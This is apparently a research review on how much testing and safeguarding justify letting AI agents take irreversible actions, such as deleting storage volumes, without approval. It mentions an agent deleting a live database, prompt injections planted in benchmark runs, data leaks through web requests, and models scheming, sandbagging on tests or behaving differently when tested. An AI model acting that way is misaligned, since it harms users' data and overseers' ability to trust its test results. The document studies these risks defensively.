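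For the finance team's disk, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Snapshot before deletion | Yes, if it is complete and the company keeps it past the quarter-end |
| Recycle bin | Only if the retention period lasts past the quarter-end |
| Trial run | No, because the command would have worked as expected |
| Compensating action | No, because no further action can recreate unique data |
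| Permission to delete only volumes tagged as temporary | Yes, if nobody gave the disk that tag |
| Spending limit | No, because deleting costs nothing |
| Backup the agent can't reach | Yes, if somebody made it after the disk was last used and the company still has it |

The snapshot is the best choice here because it is cheap and, unlike the tags, doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the disk is for.

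### Reversibility classes

A company with hundreds of tools needs a way to decide which calls require these protections. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a default policy. They also drafted a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

| Class | Meaning | Default policy | Tools |
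|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action can make up for the call at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorization | 115 |

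The program that applies the classes looks up the tool and its arguments without using a language model, unlike the permission classifiers discussed earlier, so an agent can't get an action approved by arguing for it. The program treats an unknown tool as R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class. A company can lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state, but the company must confirm the copy before each call, and if the copy fails, the original class applies. The program doesn't make the copy or check that it works.

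By these definitions, deleting the storage volume without a backup is R4. With a confirmed snapshot that the agent can restore, it becomes R1. If only an administrator can restore the snapshot, the deletion is R3 and the agent has to ask, even though a copy outside the agent's control is safer from the agent's mistakes. A good compromise is to let the agent restore copies but not delete them.

Waghmare and Sufi then applied the scheme to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. In 949 of these runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link it to a particular action. Their guard would have paused all 29 actions for approval. A simple rule requiring approval for every change but not for reading would have paused 18.

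All 11 of the additional cases depend on how the guard classifies web requests. An agent can leak private data through the address of a page it requests, so once the agent has read any data, the guard classifies a request to an unapproved site as R4. If it classifies such requests as ordinary reading, it also stops only 18. The result is a good reason to monitor what an agent can send out through tools that seem only to read, but these cases were attacks, so it provides little evidence about overreach.

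In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have prompted users 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The difference is small, but both totals are high. With the guard, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without a prompt. Since people refuse fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts, users could still approve things they shouldn't. We also can't tell from the recordings what the agent would have done after a refusal.

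### When undo erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an action work, particularly when someone else has made changes since.

In the file experiments, an agent edited a text file and a person then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the person's work in all four test files. A more careful method compared the saved version with the current one and removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

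In Git, the usual undo command removes the latest commit, or saved set of changes. This worked when the latest commit was the agent's. If a colleague had committed afterward, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. If the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions of a project, undoing the commit restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge.

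The least obvious failure occurred in the experiments with SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased the colleague's row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so an automatic check against that state would have reported a successful recovery. When the agent had changed existing values, a safer method restored the saved values only if nobody had changed that row since.

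A test of undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. Waghmare and Sufi designed these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results show how recovery can fail but not how often it does. They also made the changes one after another and did not test two people writing at once.

The registry is less reliable than the experiments. Its labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Sufi alone reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher, meaning less recoverable. He confirmed one of the 31 tools that the registry labels R1, the class in which an agent may act without asking. If his ratings are more accurate, the registry would let agents act alone too often. The recorded runs also come from an older model, Claude 3.7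 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, and newer agents may choose different actions.

### Looking for an undo before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, under what conditions, and what would be lost. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software searches these entries for steps that would undo it, checks their conditions against the current database, and combines them into a sequence.

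Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a step that leaves a cost such as a cancellation fee scores lower, and an effect that nobody can reverse scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with mixed results. Scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. In the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average score (out of 1) by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but lowered it for the two strongest. In the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, probably because it often blocked legitimate returns and exchanges.

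The search for an undo sequence may not explain the improvement. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed so many of the airline entries that POLAR refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Blocking an agent that often makes wrong bookings will improve its results, whether or not the block distinguishes good bookings from bad. Kang and colleagues accept that they haven't shown an advantage over blanket refusal, and they did not measure how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR also never carries out the undo sequence, so a call that passes may still turn out to be permanent.

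POLAR has trouble with returns because it treats irreversibility as a reason to refuse. A customer who asks for a return has authorized it, so the agent should usually confirm the details and go ahead. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the customer for consent, but they have no reliable results for it.

### What nobody can recover

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages as irreversible. Backups can make the data recoverable, but they do much less for transactions, messages, or physical harm.

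A company can replace a leaked password, but not a leaked medical history. A bank can stop a check before it pays out, which is Garcia-Molina and Salem's example of compensation. Once the recipient has withdrawn the money, the company needs the recipient's cooperation or a court to get it back. Physical harm may have no remedy. Garcia-Molina and Salem mention a transaction that fires a missile, and an agent that sets the wrong dose on a medical pump could also do permanent damage.

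Other people's responses are the hardest effects to trace. Suppose an agent wrongly announces that a medicine has been recalled. The company can publish a correction within the hour, but some patients will already have thrown their tablets away, and some will never see the correction. The company has no record of who these patients are.

For these actions, protection has to come before the action takes effect. The company can hold an announcement for an hour, limit the size of a payment or deny the agent access to the medical records. The delay only helps if someone checks the announcement during that hour, which brings back the problems of human review.

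### Does easy recovery encourage riskier delegation?

A company that trusts its recycle bin to restore deleted volumes will reasonably let agents delete more of them with less review. Whether the recycle bin makes the company safer overall depends on how often recovery fails and how much less careful the company becomes.

At the earlier error rate of 1 in 1,000, the average loss per deletion is $500 without review and $250 with an engineer who catches half the mistakes. Without review but with a recycle bin that fails to save the disk in 1% of cases, the loss is about $5. The bin would have to fail about half the time before the engineer was the better protection.

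Now suppose the company relies on the bin and switches to a cheaper agent or gives vaguer instructions, so that one deletion in ten is wrong. The average loss rises to about $505 per deletion, slightly more than with the careful agent and no bin.

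## How much testing would justify letting an agent act alone?

The calculations so far assume that the agent's error rate is known, but the company has to estimate it. An agent good enough to delete storage volumes alone will get through most tests without a mistake, so the company has to interpret a clean record carefully.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has judged n volumes in a test without a wrong deletion. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

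(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon still can't rule out a rate of 3%.

If the agent makes one wrong deletion during the test, the calculation uses the probability of at most one failure, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 4.74/n, so the company needs 58% more trials to support the same limit than it would with no failures.

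| Upper limit on the error rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 7,400 | 22,000 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 237,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The storage agent's threshold was 1 in 50,000, or 1 in 7,400 after allowing for the engineer's mistaken refusals. If the agent proposes ten deletions a day, the 150,000 trials needed for the first threshold would take 41 years in real use, and the 22,000 needed for the second would take six.

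Good agents often fail this kind of test. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 150,000 errs at a third of the rate the company allows, but it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 150,000 trials.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the error rate. Using it in a decision calculation for the sake of caution can backfire, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. For example, an agent with 300 clean trials has an upper limit of 1 in 100. A contractor known to make one mistake in 200 looks safer, although the agent may be far better and have had fewer trials. The paper recommends using whatever is already known about the system, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions give different answers. After 300 clean trials, two common ones give average error rates of about 1 in 300 and 1 in 600.

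*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the formula for clean records to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate) without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

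These figures assume that the cars and roads don't change. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who later revised the calculation defends it as a best case. A safety claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

### When testing takes centuries

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a computer would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear, on average. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year and called such requirements "ultra-high reliability".

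Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They did this for six real programs, and the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer follows the majority. This works best if the versions fail independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that two versions rarely fail together takes about as much testing as proving that the whole system rarely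 fails.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If the computer handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the required testing would shrink from over a million years to 1.3 years. The storage agent is such a system, because it deletes a few volumes a day and the company can run thousands of simulated cases at once. But someone also has to know the right answer in each case, and finding out whether anybody needs each of 150,000 volumes is much harder than buying computing time for 150,000 trials.

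### Evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the car as a complete unknown, although its makers must have had some reason to trust it before putting it on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this earlier confidence. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding design goal ε. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits this statement. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, and otherwise it is just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to demonstrate. After n clean trials, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

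θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million clean miles, instead of 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. For the storage agent, the same formula gives about 38,000 and 260,000 trials at those confidence levels, respectively. No amount of clean testing can support a limit stricter than the design goal.

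The 90% initial confidence also needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and they expect much of the confidence to come from simple safety components. The program that confirms a snapshot before each deletion is one such component, and it is short enough for engineers to check every path through it. Nobody can yet do this with a language model. It is therefore easier to justify high initial confidence that no data will be lost than that the agent knows which disks people need.

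Gradual deployment can add more evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) defines a system's "confidence horizon" as how much longer it can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level. Safe operation extends this horizon. For example, suppose the company is 90% sure that its safeguards rule out a permanent loss. After any number of deletions without a permanent loss, the chance of one in the same number of further deletions is at most 2.6%, however likely losses are if the company is wrong. If the company is only 50% sure, that chance can be as high as 17%.

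Testing works best for narrow tasks in protected surroundings. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars on public roads with a self-moving crane in a factory, and an agent whose only permission is to delete disks in one account is closer to the crane. A month without complaints is weak evidence, because the finance team may not notice that its disk is gone until the end of the quarter. Running ten copies of the agent would build a track record faster, but they would also delete ten times as many disks before the first complaint.

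### Where agents break the assumptions

These formulas all assume that the trials are independent and that the agent and its work stay the same. A company could reach 150,000 trials by running 1,000 test volumes 150 times each. If the agent judges each volume the same way every time, the company has only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1 in 333.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that an agent's steps also depend on what came earlier in the session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), one open model behaved safely in 59% of tests at the start of a session and in about 80% later on. Yue's agent had the opposite problem and lost her instruction only after the session had grown long. A company couldn't measure either agent's error rate once and rely on it.

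A test run counts as a real trial only if the agent reaches a point where it could do something unsafe. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), 35% to 49% of tasks failed before that point, for example because the agent couldn't log in. A run in which the agent never finds the delete command doesn't show that it would have used the command correctly. If the storage test lost runs at that rate, the company would need 230,000 to 290,000 runs to get 150,000 real trials.

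Other failures are hard to detect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an inexpensive model that passed 29.6% of its airline tasks on a single run but only 8.0% on all five runs. No error message appeared when the model broke the airline's policy, so an operator would not have known which results to reject.

Test conditions are also usually tidier than real ones. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models with tools that returned faulty results without an error message. The agents reported a wrong count in 74% of these runs. In the storage example, a billing query might return only the first page of records and leave out the finance team's disk. A test in which every query worked would not show how the agent handles this.

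The mix of cases in the test set matters as well. If one candidate volume in a hundred is a disk someone uses once a quarter, and the agent gets all of those wrong, its error rate is at least 1 in 100. A test set with no quarterly disks could still give it a perfect score. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for driverless vehicles and similar systems, therefore estimates a separate failure rate for each kind of situation.

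Moving the agent to another department changes the mix again. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record should count in a new setting. In its example, the agent has 200 clean trials in the new setting, and adding 1,000 clean trials from the old one raises confidence only from 84% to 90%.

The assumptions are even less accurate when an attacker chooses the agent's inputs. If one misleading volume label in a million would fool the agent, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

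Several copies of a model don't provide independent checks. Suppose three agents vote on each deletion, and each is wrong once in 1,000 votes. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million. But if all three run on the same model and treat anything unattached for forty days as unused, they will be wrong together, and the majority will still be wrong once in 1,000 votes. A permission classifier that runs on the agent's own model has the same problem.

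Finally, developers replace their models every few months. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version would need. If the old car has completed its 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the strong initial confidence applied only to the old design. For the storage agent, the corresponding figures are about 10,000 and 96,000 new trials. An assessor would struggle to justify 99% confidence in a new language model, because newer models in two families were worse than their predecessors at stopping when they should in the AgentAbstain tests.

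### Measuring the reliability of current agents

Most benchmarks report how often an agent completes its tasks, usually from a single run of each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured other properties with twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost |
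| Robustness | 3 | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. Each task gets a consistency score of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed and two fail.

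Accuracy rose much faster over the two years than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to how the user phrased a request.

Predictability matters most for deciding when an agent should ask for authorization. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but they were not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that is right in 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the 10% of cases it should ask about.

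Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but leave safety out, because good results elsewhere would hide rare catastrophes. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a reason to reject an agent, however well it does otherwise.

Their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that loses a database in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs. A company that cares about irreversible actions should look at the number of serious violations instead of the score.

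The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. But the customer service test had only 26 usable tasks. Five runs of each make 130 trials, so even a perfect record would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 43. The tests also included no attacks, used one harness for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. They are useful for comparing agents and finding weaknesses, but they are about a thousand times too small to show whether the storage agent meets its threshold.

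Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but that rate may be unacceptable if nobody does.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to supplement test results with reasons to think the test resembles real use and an account of what happens if it doesn't. For the storage agent, it would include the test results, the reasons to believe the test volumes are typical, the evidence that snapshots can be restored, and the doubts that remain.

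In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good at concealment as the most skilled humans, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found several weaknesses:

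- The main claim does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition.
- The published case does not specify whether "the model" includes tools, memory and safeguards, or who inside Google would use it.
- The tests give moderate support to narrow claims about the test tasks, but only weak support to claims about real use. The case also doesn't rule out that the model deliberately did badly.
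- Google lists objections to its own argument, but does not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it is acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues also argue that severe harm does not require skilled concealment. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, one bad change with privileged access was enough to cause the damage. This objection matters most for irreversible actions, because an agent can delete the finance team's disk through an ordinary misjudgment, just as the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database.

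The reviewers held Google's case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although it may have been only a research exercise, and they didn't have access to any unpublished analysis. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) also finds limitations in how alignment researchers build safety cases, and draws on established safety engineering to improve them.

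A well-written safety case can still fail if nobody responsible understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose that decision makers list what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent, but have not yet tested whether it reveals what real decision makers understand. The example also showed that a company building on another developer's model needs a safety case for that model, which developers do not currently provide to their customers.

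### An evidence plan for the storage agent

The company can do much of this work for a single, narrow class of action.

**Defining the action.** The agent may delete volumes in one cloud account that have been unattached for at least 40 days. A separate program passes on the delete command only after confirming that a complete snapshot exists, and the agent can't delete that snapshot. The company keeps each snapshot for 100 days, long enough to include the next quarter-end, and the deletion becomes permanent when the snapshot expires. All the agent's other actions still need human approval.

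The company accepts at most one permanent loss in 50,000 deletions. A loss now requires both a wrong deletion and a failed snapshot. If at most 1 in 500 deletions is wrong and at most 1 in 100 snapshots fails, the combined rate is at most 1 in 50,000. The company can support these limits with 1,500 clean decisions and 300 clean restorations, instead of 150,000 clean deletions. This gives at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. For 95%, the numbers rise to about 1,850 and 370.

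The multiplication is valid only if snapshots fail no more often for the disks that the agent misjudges than for other disks. For example, the finance team's database might be spread over two volumes, and snapshots taken at different times might be inconsistent with each other. The company should therefore test restoration on disks in occasional use as well as abandoned ones.

The company can test the agent using old account records, which supply the right answers. It shows the agent a volume as it appeared on some past date, then checks whether anyone attached it later. The test needs 1,500 different volumes, including many quarterly disks, and some of the billing queries should return incomplete results. If the agent makes one mistake, the company extends the test to about 2,370 volumes. It has to set this rule in advance, since otherwise it could keep adding trials until the result looked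 good.

A company with too few old volumes to run this test may do better to keep asking an engineer to approve each deletion. At $5 per approval, 200 deletions a year cost $1,000 in the engineer's time.

For the next quarter, the agent works on the real account, but software records its decisions without carrying them out. At ten decisions a day, this produces about 900. A clean record would by itself support an upper limit of only 1 in 300 on the error rate, but the trial also shows whether the real volumes resemble those in the test. The company counts a decision as correct only after a quarter-end has passed and nobody has needed the disk.

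The company then gives the agent authority to delete up to ten volumes a day, starting with a stage of 100 deletions. After each clean stage, the company waits for the next quarter-end and may then allow as many more deletions as the agent has completed so far. The daily limit stays at ten so that, if the agent is wrong about quarterly disks, it can't delete hundreds of them before anyone notices.

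**State what would withdraw it.** Approval prompts return for every deletion if any of the following happens:

- The company permanently loses data that somebody needed, or a snapshot fails to restore.
- The agent deletes something outside the defined class, or tries to change the snapshots or the rules that protect them.
- The agent makes five or more wrong deletions in 900, even if the company recovers every disk. An agent that met the 1 in 500 limit would do this less than 4% of the time.
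- The developer replaces the model, or the company changes the agent's instructions, its tools or the way teams use storage.
- The agent turns out to behave differently when it recognizes a test.

When its model changes, the agent goes back to the test stage, and its old record counts only to the extent that the company can justify believing the new version is no worse. Software outside the agent should restore the approval prompts automatically, because otherwise the agent could delete another ten volumes a day while people discuss what went wrong.

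## What do other industries and current rules require before a machine acts alone?

Machines already take irreversible actions without human approval. Implanted defibrillators shock hearts, rockets destroy themselves, brokers' software trades shares, and driverless cars turn across traffic. The evidence for these machines varies widely, and some make far more mistakes than a company would accept from an agent that deletes storage volumes.

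### Defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors a patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. The patient may die within minutes, so the device can't wait for a doctor.

Doctors accept implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) because trials found that patients who have them live longer. In MADIT II, a randomized trial of 1,232 patients with hearts weakened by a heart attack, 14.2% of those with an ICD died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8% of those without one. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* attributes the devices' spread to this and other large trials.

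ICDs also shock many patients who don't need a shock. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that 13% of the MADIT II patients with an ICD had an inappropriate shock within two years. That is roughly two patients shocked inappropriately for every death prevented. In PRAETORIAN, a more recent trial, the rate was about 10% after one year and 15% after five. The most common cause is that the device mistakes another fast rhythm for a deadly one.

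The rate varies between groups of patients. *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* (Streitner, Herrmann and colleagues, 2013) followed 561 patients for a median of four years. In that time, 74 had at least one correct shock and 51 had at least one wrong one. *Comparison and predictors of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy for primary and secondary prevention* found a much lower rate among 482 patients. In that study, 9.1% of patients had a correct first shock and 1.5% had a wrong one, but these figures leave out later shocks.

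A wrong shock from an implanted defibrillator is painful and can be traumatic, but it is unclear whether it also shortens life. According to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, older studies linked wrong shocks to a 1.5- to 2-fold increase in mortality, but a newer analysis of five trials found a higher risk of death only after a first correct shock. Patients who need a shock have sicker hearts, which may explain that result.

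Doctors tolerate these errors because a missed shock is usually much worse than a needless one. For the storage volume, acting wrongly is worse than not acting, because a wrong deletion costs $500,000 and waiting costs $40 a month.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

A flight termination system destroys a rocket that strays toward people. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sends the command. In an autonomous system, a computer on the rocket compares the rocket's path with limits that people set before launch, and sends the command itself if the rocket crosses them.

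The US launch rule *14 CFR § 417.309* (2011) required flight termination systems, whether autonomous or not, to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule instead required an analysis of the design, including a search for single faults that could disable the system and a statistically valid reliability model. Engineers can do this analysis because they can test the components separately and know how they fit together.

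The figure covers whether the system works when it should, but not whether its limits are in the right place. People set those limits before launch, so the computer carries out a decision they have already made. An agent that judges whether a disk is "unused" has to make more of the decision itself.

Current US launch rules set stricter requirements when a failure could do more harm. According to a notice in the Federal Register, operators may use a reduced-reliability flight safety system instead of a highly reliable one when a failure would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties on average. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Computing System Safety* (2021) explains the rule for software, which requires a launch operator to identify every computing item that affects safety, set requirements for each according to how critical it is, and follow a development process.

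### Reliability standards in aviation and process control

Aviation has the best-known reliability figure. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour (Vincent, 2021, *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*).

Chemical plants and similar facilities use the international standard IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, each level limits how often the equipment may fail when needed.

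| System | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Emergency equipment, level 1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| Emergency equipment, level 2 | 1 in 100 demands |
| Emergency equipment, level 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Emergency equipment, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| Rocket flight termination system | 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence |
| Airliner system whose failure would be catastrophic | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

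The storage agent's original threshold of 1 in 50,000 would fall in level 4, the strictest. With a confirmed snapshot, the agent is allowed one error in 500 deletions and the snapshot one failure in 100, so each needs only about level 2. Plant engineers combine protections in the same way, but must also show that one fault won't disable both.

Both fields require more than testing to prove that software meets the strictest figures. They prescribe how engineers must specify, write, review and test it, with stricter rules where a failure would do more harm. These rules are hard to apply to a language model, because its behavior comes from training and engineers can't trace a decision back to a written requirement.

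Aircraft manufacturers must comply with the regulation on aircraft systems, but the FAA's draft *System Design and Analysis* (2022) is advisory. It describes one acceptable way to show compliance, and a manufacturer may propose another.

### Automated trading and Knight Capital

Trading software sends orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. In 2012, Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes while people were watching its system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the loss in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

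When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, a technician missed one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The old function was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares without retesting the function, so on August 1, 2012, the server kept trading on customer orders that were already complete.

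Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same error on those servers.

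Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. It lost an average of about $10 million per minute. At that rate, even a competent person who needed five minutes to find the off-switch would have let about $50 million in losses build up. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on someone interrupting a fast agent.

The federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders which would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or which look like errors or duplicates. It doesn't require a person to approve each order. Brokers must directly and exclusively manage these financial controls, review them every year, and have their chief executive certify them.

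The SEC fined Knight $12 million, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The rule hasn't eliminated the problem. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists firms' recent failings, such as setting limits that make no sense for their business.

A daily limit on an agent's payments is the same kind of control, as long as the agent can't change the limit. The SEC also found that Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. A company that lets agents act alone should write such instructions in advance.

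### Driverless cars

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

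Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and published the data so that others can check it. It adjusted the human injury figure for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

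These records come from cars that already had permission to drive. Before its cars get that permission, Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether they are ready. It has added cities and kinds of road over time.

The comparison also excludes freeways for human drivers, so it says little about how safe Waymo's cars are there.

A regulator could withdraw permission for driverless cars to use freeways, where the evidence is weak, and still allow them on city streets. Similarly, if an agent made a mistake with a database, a company could withdraw its permission to act alone on databases and still let it delete test volumes. This only works if the company grants permission for each class of action separately.

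### What made approval possible

Five things helped regulators and doctors accept these machines, though no machine had all of them to the same degree:

| Condition | Existing machines | General-purpose agent | Agent that only deletes storage volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | An ICD decides whether to shock; a rocket's computer decides whether to destroy it | Does whatever its tools allow | Decides whether to delete a volume in one account |
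| Fixed software | Engineers test each version before use | The model, instructions and tools change often | Possible if the company can keep the same model version |
| Measurable environment | Sensors record heart rhythm, position or traffic | Important facts may be in a colleague's head | Records show past use, but not always future need |
| Known cost of delay | Often seconds or minutes | Depends on the task | About $40 a month |
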